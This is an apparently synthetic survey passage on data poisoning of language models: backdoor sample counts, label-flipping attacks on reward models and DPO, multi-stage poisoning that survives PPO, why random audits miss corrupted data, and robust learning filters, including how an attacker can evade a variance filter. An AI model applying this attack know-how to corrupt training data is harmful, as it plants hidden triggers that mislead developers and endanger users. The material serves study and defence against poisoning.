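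The number of corrupted examples needed depends heavily on what the model has to learn. In one variant of the experiment by Bowers and colleagues, the classifier had to learn a finer distinction, and the number needed rose from 32 to 256. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that made an AI agent use a software tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 corrupted examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed.

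| Experiment | Size of training data | Corrupted examples | Share of the data | Backdoor's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, smallest model | 12 billion tokens | 250 documents | 0.0035% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | From 5–9% down to 0.05–0.09% | Above 80% |
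| Bowers and colleagues, open model | 8,000 to 33,000 examples | 32 | 0.4% down to 0.1% | About 100% |
| *SilentCall* | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | About 1,000 | 56% down to 24% | At least 90% in many runs |

Larger models may take fewer corrupted examples to compromise. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that 23 corrupted examples, or 4.2% of a small training set, made a backdoor reliable in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while 15 or fewer were enough in a model with 7 billion. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of bad data.

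According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, a model that learns from fewer examples can support a stronger defence, because it needs less clean data to classify an ordinary request correctly. But the same ability lets it learn an attacker's pattern from fewer corrupted examples. Such models could therefore be safer against targeted attacks on ordinary requests, if developers use suitable defences, while also being easier to backdoor.

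Attacks without a trigger can also succeed with little corrupted data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that corrupting 1% of a 6,000-example training set could raise a jailbreak classifier's error rate on chosen groups of inputs to as much as 100%.

### What more honest data can and cannot do

More honest data helps only if some of it resembles the target. If one kind of request makes up 0.1% of honest data, a dataset of 33,000 examples contains about 33 such requests, and an attacker who adds records needs about 33 to produce a tie. In a dataset of 3.3 million, the attacker needs about 3,300. But a backdoor that takes 32 examples in the smaller dataset might take hardly more in the larger one, if the pattern in the experiments continues that far. The developer cannot easily prevent this by adding correctly labelled examples with the trigger, because only the attacker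 knows the trigger.

Random audits also become less effective as datasets grow if the number of corrupted examples stays fixed. If 32 of 33,000 examples are corrupted, a reviewer who checks 500 at random has about a 61% chance of seeing none of them. With 330,000 examples, that chance rises to about 95%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer must check about 9% of the dataset, whatever its size. With 250 corrupted documents, the reviewer must check 1.2%, or about 3 billion tokens in the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues. The reviewer would also have to recognize the corrupted document as suspicious.

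## Corrupted comparisons in reward-model training

Choosing the better of two answers is a yes-or-no decision, so the limits for harm classifiers also apply to how often a reward model ranks two answers in the wrong order. They do not cover what happens when a developer trains a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model that misranks 1% of pairs can lead that language model to give harmful answers most of the time.

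### Ranking as classification

Each comparison can be treated as one input, made up of a prompt and two answers A and B, with the label 1 if A is better and 0 if B is. A reward model r is then a classifier that outputs 1 when r(A) is higher than r(B). Its *ranking error* is the probability that it puts a fresh pair in the wrong order. The earlier proofs therefore apply to reward models too. An attacker who adds comparisons can force a ranking error of η/(1 − η), and one who flips labels can force 2η. In a pool of 700,000 comparisons, 3,500 flipped labels are enough to make a ranking error of 1% unachievable.

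The proofs require two scoring rules that differ only on the disputed pairs, and such rules are harder to find for rankings than for harm labels. Three answers form three pairs, which an unrestricted classifier could label in eight ways, but only six of these correspond to a ranking. A model that scores A above B and B above C cannot score C above A. An attacker who wants C above A must therefore overturn another pair as well, and the honest labels on that pair count against the attack. If two answers are next to each other in the ranking, the attacker can swap them without overturning any other pair.

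Corrupted labels can also do damage without changing the order. If a share w of the labels on a pair favours A, the Bradley-Terry model fits a lead of

r(A) − r(B) = ln(w / (1 − w)).

If an attacker flips enough labels to lower that share from 88% to 68%, the lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.75, but the ranking error stays at zero.

### Three answers to one prompt

The size of the lead matters because the developer uses the scores to train a *policy*, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage. As Yang and colleagues recount, the best policy for this objective gives answer y the probability

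π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.5, each extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.4.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a careful one (A), a vague one (B) and a harmful one (C). The reference policy writes A 60% of the time, B 39.75% and C 0.25%. The honest scores are 2, 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the trained policy writes A 91.8% of the time, B 8.2% and C 0.007%.

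The developer samples pairs of different answers from the reference policy and collects 10,000 comparisons, about 9,900 between A and B, 60 between A and C, and 40 between B and C. If the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, C wins about 18 of its 100 comparisons. An attacker then flips labels in favour of C. The 9,900 comparisons between A and B keep the scores of A and B one point apart, so only C's score moves.

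| Labels flipped | Corruption rate | Fitted score of C | Pairs in the wrong order | How often the policy writes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.007% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 1.9 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 0.6% | 2.9 | 1% | 2.4% |
| 80 | 0.8% | 5.6 | 1% | 84% |

The last 20 flips leave the ranking error at 1%, but they raise the policy's use of the harmful answer from 2.4% to 84%. A developer who tested the reward model on held-out pairs would see the same accuracy with or without those flips.

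The penalty determines how much this error affects the policy. At β = 1, the same 80 flips make the policy write C about 11% of the time. With almost no penalty, the policy nearly always writes the highest-scoring answer, so slightly more than 40 flips would be enough to make it nearly always write C. Ranking error can also overstate the danger. If a reward model misranks two harmful answers that both score far below A, the policy will still almost never write either one.

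The formula describes a perfectly optimized policy. Reinforcement learning improves a policy using answers it generates, and this policy initially generates C only once in 400 attempts. C's high score might therefore affect a real training run late or not at all.

### How far one flipped label can move the policy

Yang and colleagues calculated the exact effect of a flipped label on a simple kind of policy, called *log-linear*, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In a log-linear policy, each answer a to a prompt has a fixed feature vector ψ(a) of length at most 1. The answer's probability is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(a)), where θ is the vector of weights that training adjusts. Training minimizes the sum of the losses on all comparisons plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_μ‖², for moving away from the reference policy's weights θ_μ. The gradient of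 this total is zero at the minimum.

Take one comparison between answers a and a′:

1. Let o be 1 if the label favours a and −1 if it favours a′. Let Δψ be ψ(a) − ψ(a′).
2. Let q measure how much more the policy favours a over a′ than the reference policy does, as a difference of log probabilities. The loss is −log σ(oβq), and its gradient is −oβσ(−oβq)Δψ.
3. Flipping the label changes the gradient to oβσ(oβq)Δψ.
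4. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the flip has shifted the gradient by v = oβΔψ.

A flip shifts the gradient by a vector that does not depend on the weights θ, so the shift is the same at every point in training. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so no shift is longer than 2β.

Now suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights θ†. Let g† be the gradient of the clean total loss at θ†. For training to stop there, the shifts from all the flipped labels must add up to −g†. Since each is at most 2β long, the attacker needs at least

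‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips. If a leftover gradient of length t is acceptable, the minimum is (‖g†‖ − t)/(2β).

For example, suppose 1,000 comparisons each pair a plain answer with a long-winded one. The only feature is 0.5 for plain answers and −0.5 for long-winded ones, so Δψ is 1. Let β be 0.1 and θ_μ be 0, with no penalty. If 700 labels mark the plain answer as better, training ends at θ = 8.47, where σ(0.1θ) = 0.7. The policy is then about 4,800 times as likely to write the plain answer as the long-winded one.

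The attacker wants the reverse, θ† = −8.47. A policy with that weight predicts that plain answers win 300 comparisons, but they win 700, so the gradient at θ† is −0.1 × (700 − 300) = −40. Each flip shifts the gradient by 0.1, so the attacker needs 40/0.1 = 400 flips. The general bound gives only 40/0.2 = 200, because it allows feature differences twice as large.

### Targets that no small attack can reach

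The attacker can flip each label only once and can use only the shifts that the dataset offers. Yang and colleagues note that deciding whether any selection of these shifts comes within t of −g† is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The task is similar to choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to an exact total.

This difficulty gives a developer little protection, because it concerns the hardest datasets and an attacker can settle for an approximate solution. It also assumes that each label is either flipped or left unchanged. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) let the attacker change the probability of each label by any amount, as if very many people had labelled every pair. For a reward model with fixed features, finding the smallest successful attack then becomes a convex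 problem, a kind that computers solve routinely.

Proving that a target is out of reach can be easier. Yang and colleagues give two conditions, either of which guarantees that no K flips suffice. The first uses the matrix V whose columns are the shifts, and its norm ‖V‖, the most by which V can stretch a vector:

‖g†‖ − t > √K · ‖V‖.

The second uses the length L of the longest shift and the *coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two shifts. Coherence is 1 if two shifts are parallel and 0 if all are at right angles:

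(‖g†‖ − t)² > L²(K + μK(K − 1)).

The right-hand side is an upper limit on the squared length of a sum of K shifts, with K terms for the shifts themselves and K(K − 1) for their overlaps. In the example with plain answers, all the shifts are parallel, and with t = 0 the condition becomes 40 > 0.1K. This rules out every attack with fewer than 400 flips, which is the number an attack actually needs. Shifts that point in different directions have a shorter sum. Yang and colleagues built a test set of 200 shifts with a coherence of about 0.2, where the sum of any ten is at most 5.3 times as long as a single shift.

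These certificates have a narrow scope. A dataset that meets neither condition may still be safe, and each certificate covers only one target policy and requires the clean labels. The certificates also depend on the log-linear form. In a neural network, the shift caused by a flip changes with the weights, and the loss may have many minima. The shifts are constant again for a reward model with fixed features, but limiting the change in reward does not limit the resulting change in the policy.

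Yang and colleagues also tested label flips on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They built the target from seven known flips, so they knew the attack was possible. Flipping seven labels, or 14% of the total, produced a policy that was 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target.

### When the required share is constant and when it is small

Every honest comparison that contradicts the target adds to g†. If the number of such comparisons grows with the dataset, the attacker needs more flips. With 10,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, the attack on plain answers takes 4,000 flips, which is still 40% of the data.

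An attacker needs to corrupt only a small share of the data when few honest comparisons bear on the target. Suppose 50 comparisons in a dataset of 100,000 concern a topic that has its own feature, and 35 of their labels favour the better answer. Reversing that preference at equal strength takes 20 flips, or 0.02% of the data. The same concentration produces the dη bound for targeted attacks. If no comparison involves the feature, no shift points in its direction, so flips alone cannot teach the policy anything about it. An attacker who can only flip labels therefore cannot plant a trigger that is missing from the data, but one who can also write prompts may be able to.

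Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied attackers who add comparisons and can find a pair of answers with any feature difference they want. For a reward model that is linear in its features, and comparisons of single answers, they proved that the number needed is at most about

(λ‖ω†‖² + 2N‖ω†‖) / 0.28,

where N is the number of honest comparisons, ω† is the set of reward weights that leads to the target policy, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The bound grows in proportion to N, but it is generous. If ω† has length 1, the second term alone allows the attacker seven comparisons for every honest one.

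Yang and colleagues describe this linear growth as necessary for the attacker, but the theorem proves only that this many comparisons are sufficient. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound, which covers DPO, becomes uninformative for large datasets because it subtracts N. Linear growth is necessary at least in cases like the plain-answer example, where all the honest data contradict the target.

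With no honest data, only the first term remains, and the number is fixed. The same calculation applies if none of the honest comparisons involve the attacker's feature, because then only the penalty resists the change. This would help explain why, in the experiments on language models and harm classifiers, the number of examples needed for a backdoor barely grew with the dataset.

Kusaka and colleagues found another reason why an attack may be cheap. In a reward model with n fixed features, labels influence training only through n sums, one for each feature. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of flips produce the same sums and the same reward model, and the attacker can use the smallest set. Adding features to the model never makes the attack cheaper. The theory also gives a minimum cost. If u_i is the part of the intended change to label i that affects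 those sums, the attacker must change at least

Σu_i² / max|u_i|

labels in total. In simulations, savings appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

Kusaka and colleagues could moderately reduce the number of flipped labels on real data. They started with an attack that flipped 5% of labels to make models write longer answers, and used DPO to train three models with up to 13 billion parameters. On HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 comparisons released by Anthropic, they could cut the number of flips by 20% to 30%. They could cut it by 8% to 13% on a set of 73,907 comparisons, but not at all on a set of 3,820, which was smaller than the number of features. Some of the reduction on HH-RLHF weakened the attack, and one model's answers grew by 27% instead of 55%. DPO also changed the models' features during training, while the theory assumes fixed features.

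### Measured effects on reward models

In experiments without a trigger, the damage depended heavily on which labels the attacker flipped. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons. Their 3-billion-parameter model ranked 94.9% of the safety pairs correctly. Flipping a random 5% of the training labels lowered this to 93.9%, while flipping a chosen 5% lowered it to 75.1%. The chosen flips left the model's score on ordinary chat at about 90%, so an overall quality check could easily have missed the damage. Flipping even a chosen 0.5%, or about 510 labels, lowered the safety score to 86.9%.

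The loss of almost 20 points is larger than 2η, or 10 points. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees 2η for empirical risk minimization when the test pairs come from the same distribution as the clean training data. RewardBench has its own mix of pairs, and the researchers trained with the logistic loss.

An attacker who uses a trigger does not need to choose which labels to corrupt. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. A clean reward model with 7 billion parameters matched those choices on 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Corrupting a random 0.5% of the training data, about 212 comparisons, reduced this to 42.5% on pairs with the trigger, and corrupting 5% reduced it to 28%. Reversing all the clean model's rankings would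 give 27%, so the backdoor was nearly complete. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%.

Wu and colleagues also studied reward models in this early period, with an attacker who could only flip labels. Kusaka and colleagues report that Wu's experiments showed that such attacks work and that existing defences gave limited protection.

### From the reward model to the final policy

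A corrupted reward model does not always produce a corrupted policy. Rando and Tramèr trained policies against their reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The trigger clearly affected the policy at a corruption rate of 5%, ten times the rate that had misled the reward model. A rate of 3% was enough only if PPO went through the data twice or the attack was confined to one harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer used the same prompts, including the attacker's, to train both the reward model and the policy.

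DPO has proved easier to corrupt. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors through the same kind of data. They needed to corrupt 4% to 5% of the data when they picked comparisons at random, but 0.5% had a similar effect, by one of two measures of harm, when they picked them using a copy of the model trained on clean data. The most useful comparisons for attacking Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for two other models, so an attacker without access to the developer's model would probably lose much of this advantage. Making the policy more harmful in general, without a trigger, took far more corruption. Flipping a selected 25% of labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%.

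*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and corrupted several stages of training, separately and together. Corrupting 1.5% of the comparisons for DPO made a 1.7-billion-parameter model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. When the earlier training was clean, corrupting 5% of the comparisons for a reward model had almost no effect on a policy trained with PPO.

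| Study | What the researchers measured | Trigger | Corruption rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Reward model, 3 billion parameters | No | 5%, random | Safety score from 94.9% to 93.9% |
| Shi and colleagues | Reward model, 3 billion parameters | No | 5%, chosen | Safety score from 94.9% to 75.1% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 0.5%, random | Accuracy with the trigger from 73% to 42.5% |
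| Rando and Tramèr | Policy after PPO, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Yes | 5%, random | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Policy after PPO | Yes | 5%, random | Almost no effect |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Policy after DPO, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 4–5% random, or 0.5% chosen | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Policy after DPO, 1.7 billion parameters | Yes | 1.5%, random | 92.8% success with the trigger |
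| Kusaka and colleagues | Policy after DPO, 7 billion parameters | No | 5%, chosen | Answers about twice as long |

The gap between PPO and DPO conflicts with a theoretical comparison by Nika and colleagues, whose bounds suggest that DPO becomes harder to corrupt, relative to training with a reward model, as the target moves further from the reference policy. But their analysis assumes that the policy stage finds the exact optimum for the corrupted reward. In PPO, the policy must generate a harmful answer before that answer can be rewarded, and a policy that nearly always refuses seldom generates one, whereas DPO trains directly on the harmful answers in the comparisons. This difference is the most likely reason for the gap, although none of these experiments isolated it.

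Corruption in an earlier stage can remove this obstacle. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Sanderson and colleagues used 24,500 examples for this stage, including 4,500 refusals. Corrupting 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean DPO or PPO afterwards reduced its success rate to nearly zero. But when they also corrupted 5% of the comparisons for the reward model, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models, though not in the one with 1.7 billion parameters.

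Two weak attacks can combine into a strong one because the formula for the best policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by an exponential of its score. In the three-answer example, suppose corrupted fine-tuning raises the reference probability of C from 0.25% to 10%, with A at 54% and B at 36%. If the scores are uncorrupted, the trained policy produces C 0.3% of the time. If the attacker instead flips 60 labels and leaves fine-tuning alone, the policy produces C 2.4% of the time. With both attacks, it produces C 52% of the time.

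Splitting the attack also made it more effective against DPO. Corrupting 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons raised the backdoor's success from 92.8% to 100%. Sanderson and colleagues count this as the same budget as 1.5% of the comparisons, but the two percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If the preference data held about 42,500 comparisons, the split attack used roughly 450 corrupted records and the attack on DPO alone used 640, so the advantage of splitting is larger than the percentages suggest.

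A backdoor's effect after PPO depends on the order of the training stages and on whether attackers coordinate. A clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor so well that a corrupted reward model could not revive it, but a backdoor from a corrupted DPO stage lasted through PPO with a corrupted reward model. When two attackers used different triggers, one in fine-tuning and the other in reward modelling, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect after PPO and the reward-model trigger had very little.

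## Efficient learning algorithms that tolerate corrupted data

Empirical risk minimization gets close to the statistical limit on corruption, but it requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. For many hypothesis classes, every known way of finding that rule can take exponential time. Efficient algorithms either tolerate much less corruption or rely on assumptions about the inputs. Theorists have studied this trade-off most closely for linear classifiers.

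### Why the best rule is hard to find

A linear classifier, or *halfspace*, multiplies each feature by a weight and flags an input when the total exceeds a threshold. Each training example sets one linear condition on the weights. If every label is correct, linear programming quickly finds weights that meet all the conditions. If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, usually no weights meet them all, and there are more than 10^241 ways to choose which 100 conditions to ignore. A search need not try every choice, but *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) notes that minimizing the number of training errors is NP-hard.

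That does not prove that learning is hard, because an algorithm could find a good rule without finding the best one. Kearns and Li gave evidence about learning itself by linking rules that require certain features to occur together to the set cover problem. That problem asks for the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every item on a list, such as the cheapest group of suppliers that between them stock everything a shop needs. In their construction, each feature stands for a set, and a rule that rejects every negative example corresponds to a selection that covers every item. An efficient algorithm that outputs rules of this kind and tolerates malicious noise at a rate of ε/r would find covers that cost at most 2r times the minimum. When Kearns and Li wrote, the best efficient method known could return covers that exceeded the minimum cost by a factor that grew with the logarithm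 of the number of items. An efficient algorithm of this kind that tolerated a rate close to ε would therefore have been a major advance on set cover, which was already much studied.

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that no efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces can tolerate noise under every distribution of inputs.

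### What any efficient algorithm can tolerate

Kearns and Li also found a way to make any efficient algorithm for clean data tolerate some malicious noise. Let m be the number of clean examples the algorithm needs to reach an error of ε/8 at least half the time. The method has three steps:

1. Run the algorithm on m fresh examples.
2. Repeat this many times, with new examples each time.
3. Test all the resulting rules on a further sample and keep the one with the fewest disagreements.

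A run receives only clean examples with probability (1 − η)^m, which is about 1/m when η is (ln m)/m. For m = 1,000, this corruption rate is 0.69%, and about one run in 1,000 is clean. About 8,400 runs give a 98% chance that at least one is both clean and successful. The test in step 3 works as long as η is at most ε/8.

For an algorithm that uses its data well, m is of order d/ε, so the tolerable rate is of order (ε/d) ln(d/ε). For halfspaces, d is roughly the number of features. With 1,000 features and a target error of 1%, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about one corrupted example in 8,700. The statistical limit is about one in 100.

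### Filtering out coordinated records

Algorithms can tolerate more corruption if the distribution of clean inputs has a known shape. Most results assume a *log-concave* distribution, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Such a distribution has a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially. Bell curves and uniform distributions over convex regions are log-concave. A distribution is *isotropic* if it has mean zero and variance one in every direction.

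A simple way to learn a linear rule is to multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, and average the results. On clean bell-shaped data, the average points along the correct weights, so learning the rule reduces to estimating a mean. Suppose an attacker controls 5% of 100,000 records, each with 100 features.

1. A typical clean record lies at a distance of about √100 = 10 from the centre. The attacker's records also lie at a distance of 10, so none looks unusual by itself, but they all lie in the same direction, at right angles to the correct weights.
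2. The mean moves by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in that direction. This rotates the learned boundary by about 33 degrees, which gives an error of about 19%.
3. A filter computes the direction in which the data vary most. Clean data have a variance of about 1 in every direction, but in the attacker's direction the variance is 5.7.
4. The filter measures how far each record lies along that direction. Clean records almost never lie beyond 4, so it removes everything beyond 4, including all the corrupted records.
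5. It repeats the calculation until no direction has a variance above some limit, such as 1.25.

An attacker who knows the limit can stay under it by placing the records at a distance of about 2.5. The mean then moves by only 0.13, and the error is about 5%. In general, if a fraction η of the records is corrupted and placed at distance a, the mean shifts by ηa and the variance grows by about ηa². If the filter allows extra variance c, the shift cannot exceed about √(cη), however many features there are. A filter that checked only each record's distance from the centre would allow a shift of about η√d with d features, which is 5 when η is 0.05 and d is 10,000.

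Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, proved that a filter of this kind removes mostly corrupted examples when inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and the number of examples, m, is well above d². Each round removes at least 4m ln m/d corrupted examples and at most 6d ln m clean ones. Filtering followed by averaging achieves error ε while tolerating a malicious noise rate of order ε²/ln(d/ε).

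For other log-concave distributions, the average may point in a poor direction even without noise. Klivans and colleagues therefore used the average as a weak classifier and combined many of them by boosting, which gives more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Ordinary boosting would also give more weight to corrupted examples, so they used a version that limits the weight of any one example. Their algorithm tolerates a corruption rate of order ε³/ln²(d/ε).

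These rates fall steeply as the target error shrinks, but hardly at all as features are added. At a target error of 1%, the rate for the sphere exceeds the generic one only with more than roughly 21,000 features (again ignoring constants).

### Localization

Awasthi and colleagues removed the extra powers of ε. They replaced the count of training errors with the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ), where y is the label and τ sets the scale. The hinge loss is convex, which makes it fast to minimize. But minimizing it once over the whole dataset tolerates corruption only of order ε²/√d, because a few records far on the wrong side of the boundary have very large losses and shift the boundary towards them.

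Their solution was to refit the classifier repeatedly inside a shrinking band around its current boundary:

1. Start with a rough classifier.
2. Keep only the examples within a distance b of its boundary.
3. Give each remaining example a weight between 0 and 1, so that most of the total weight survives and the weighted variance is small in every direction close to the current weights. This is a softer version of the filter above.
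4. Minimize the weighted hinge loss, with τ proportional to b, among classifiers close to the current one.
5. Halve b and repeat, for about log(1/ε) stages.

Each stage needs only modest accuracy, because the classifiers still under consideration agree almost everywhere outside the band and nearly all the remaining error is inside it. If the band contains 8% of inputs, a classifier that mislabels a tenth of them adds only 0.8 percentage points to the overall error. Extreme records also do less harm, because step 2 discards everything far from the boundary.

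The attacker does the most damage by putting every corrupted record in the last band, which holds the boundary cases. If η is 0.1%, the corrupted records could make up 0.3% of a band that holds 32% of clean inputs, but 9% of a band that holds 1%. If η is 1%, they could make up half of the smallest band, and the method fails. The tolerable rate is therefore of order ε, which is a constant factor below the statistical limit and does not depend on the number of features.

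The method also needs few labels because it uses only those inside the bands. Shen (2021) showed that about d/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that only about d of them need labels. A developer could collect requests cheaply and pay experts to label only those near the current boundary.

Nasty noise is harder to handle because an attacker who can delete honest records can change the distribution of inputs inside the band. Shen proved that localization still tolerates a rate of order ε if the learner collects a new batch of data at each stage. A developer with one finished dataset does not meet this condition. For bell-shaped inputs, an earlier algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart needs only one batch.

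The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues covers only halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. On bell-shaped inputs, such a classifier flags exactly half of all requests, so it is useless as a harm classifier that should flag 1%. Two papers from late 2026 allow boundaries that miss the centre, but only when the attacker changes labels and not inputs. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) gives a faster method than the previous standard one, and *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) achieves an error within a constant factor of the best in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

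### Constant rates when there are no boundary cases

All these tolerable corruption rates shrink with the target error. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) gives conditions under which a fixed corruption rate is tolerable at every target error. The inputs must come from at most 64 log-concave clusters of equal weight, and every clean example must lie at least a certain distance (the margin) from the boundary. The algorithm finds weights for the examples that keep the variance small, then minimizes the weighted hinge loss once.

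This is consistent with the limit of ε/(1 + ε), because the proof of that limit relies on a rare input whose correct label an attacker can make ambiguous. Under Shen's conditions, almost every clean example has many others on the same side of the boundary and at about the same distance from it, too many for the attacker to outweigh.

The theorem is far from practical, because it holds only for corruption rates up to 2^−32, or one example in 4.3 billion. For a target error of 1%, the margin must be about 85 times the largest standard deviation within a cluster, and with 1,000 features the stated sample size is around ten trillion. Shen made little effort to improve the constants, but says that this approach cannot get close to a corruption rate of one half. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) adapts the method to rules that use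 only a few of the features, where the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the total number of features.

In *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, Li (2026) traces part of the problem to the use of variance. Li constructed clean data with two small, distant clusters and let the attacker add records in the same places. These records use up exactly the variance that the filter allows, and no filter that uses only variances and ignores the labels can tell them from the clean ones. Their influence is of order √η, as in the mean-estimation example. Fourth powers of the distances would reveal them. A filter that uses powers up to 2t reduces the influence to order η^(1 − 1/(2t)). At η = 1%, this falls from 10% for t = 1 to 3.2% for t = 2, leaving out a constant factor that grows with t. The running time grows exponentially with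 t. These barriers apply to filters of this type, and other efficient algorithms might avoid them.

Li also proved that, even with a margin, no algorithm can guarantee an error below η/(2(1 − η)) if the data may contain about 1/η clusters. At η = 1%, a hundred clusters are enough for one to be as rare as the corrupted data. Tolerating a constant fraction of corrupted data therefore requires every kind of request to be common.

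Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, achieved a much larger constant, and did so against nasty noise. Their algorithm sorts the examples into clusters, removes every example whose label differs from the majority in its cluster, and minimizes the hinge loss on the rest. With k classes, it tolerates a noise rate of 1/(4,096k²), or one example in 16,384 for two classes. The clusters only need bounded variance, but they must be large, and the margin must be dozens of times their spread.

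| Algorithm | Clean inputs | Attacker | Tolerable rate, constants omitted in the first five rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | Any | Malicious | (ε/d) ln(d/ε) |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2009 | Uniform on a sphere | Malicious | ε²/ln(d/ε) |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2009 | Isotropic log-concave | Malicious | ε³/ln²(d/ε) |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | Malicious | ε |
| Shen, 2021 | Isotropic log-concave | Nasty, with a new batch per stage | ε |
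| Shen, 2024 | Up to 64 log-concave clusters, wide margin | Malicious | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| Adhikari and Zeng | Large clusters, wide margin | Nasty | 1 in 16,384 |

### Richer rules and the best constant

A harm classifier may need more than one linear boundary, for example to flag a request only if it is about a pathogen and asks for a method. The 2025 work by Klivans and colleagues covers any class of rules that low-degree polynomials can approximate, as long as polynomials of the clean inputs rarely take extreme values. Every log-concave distribution meets this condition.

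Fitting a polynomial to the labels was already known to work when only the labels are corrupted. Corrupted inputs break that method because a polynomial can take enormous values far from the centre, so a single bad record there can dominate the fit. Klivans and colleagues first remove records on which some low-degree polynomial is suspiciously large, so that few of the remaining corrupted records can have a large effect, and then fit a polynomial to the rest. The error is at most 2η + ε under nasty noise, the best that a deterministic classifier can guarantee. At ε = 0.1, learning a rule that requires inputs to fall on the correct side of all k boundaries takes d^(O(log k)) time for inputs with a bell-shaped distribution, as it does when only the labels are corrupted.

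They also studied attackers who add more records than the developer has. Suppose an attacker adds 10,000 records to 10,000 clean ones, and the best rule disagrees with only 200 of the 20,000. For many classes of rules, an efficient algorithm can guarantee an error of about 2% (200/10,000), because the damage depends on how many records contradict the best rule. For some other classes, including rules in which adding a feature can only make an input more suspicious, this guarantee requires exponentially many examples.

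*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) reduced the error from 2η to η, using a randomized classifier and a clean unlabelled sample. Blanc had already proved that an error of η is achievable. The new paper showed that it can be achieved efficiently given a fast procedure for empirical risk minimization, which Blanc had left as an open question. In each round, the algorithm takes a weighted majority vote of rules, then raises the weight of any rule that the vote contradicts more often than corruption could explain. The final classifier picks one of these majority votes at random.

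For a halfspace with bell-shaped inputs, the algorithm doesn't need such a procedure. It runs in time of order d^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where d is the number of features. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but with d = 100 and ε = 0.1 it takes about 10^200 steps. Localization is much faster because it accepts an error several times larger than the optimum.

### When deleting data makes the problem harder

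With unlimited computing time, the lowest error that a method can guarantee for every distribution of inputs is about twice as high under nasty noise as under malicious noise for deterministic classifiers, and about three times as high for randomized ones. Blanc and colleagues found that, for efficient algorithms, how the two kinds of noise compare depends on whether the algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs.

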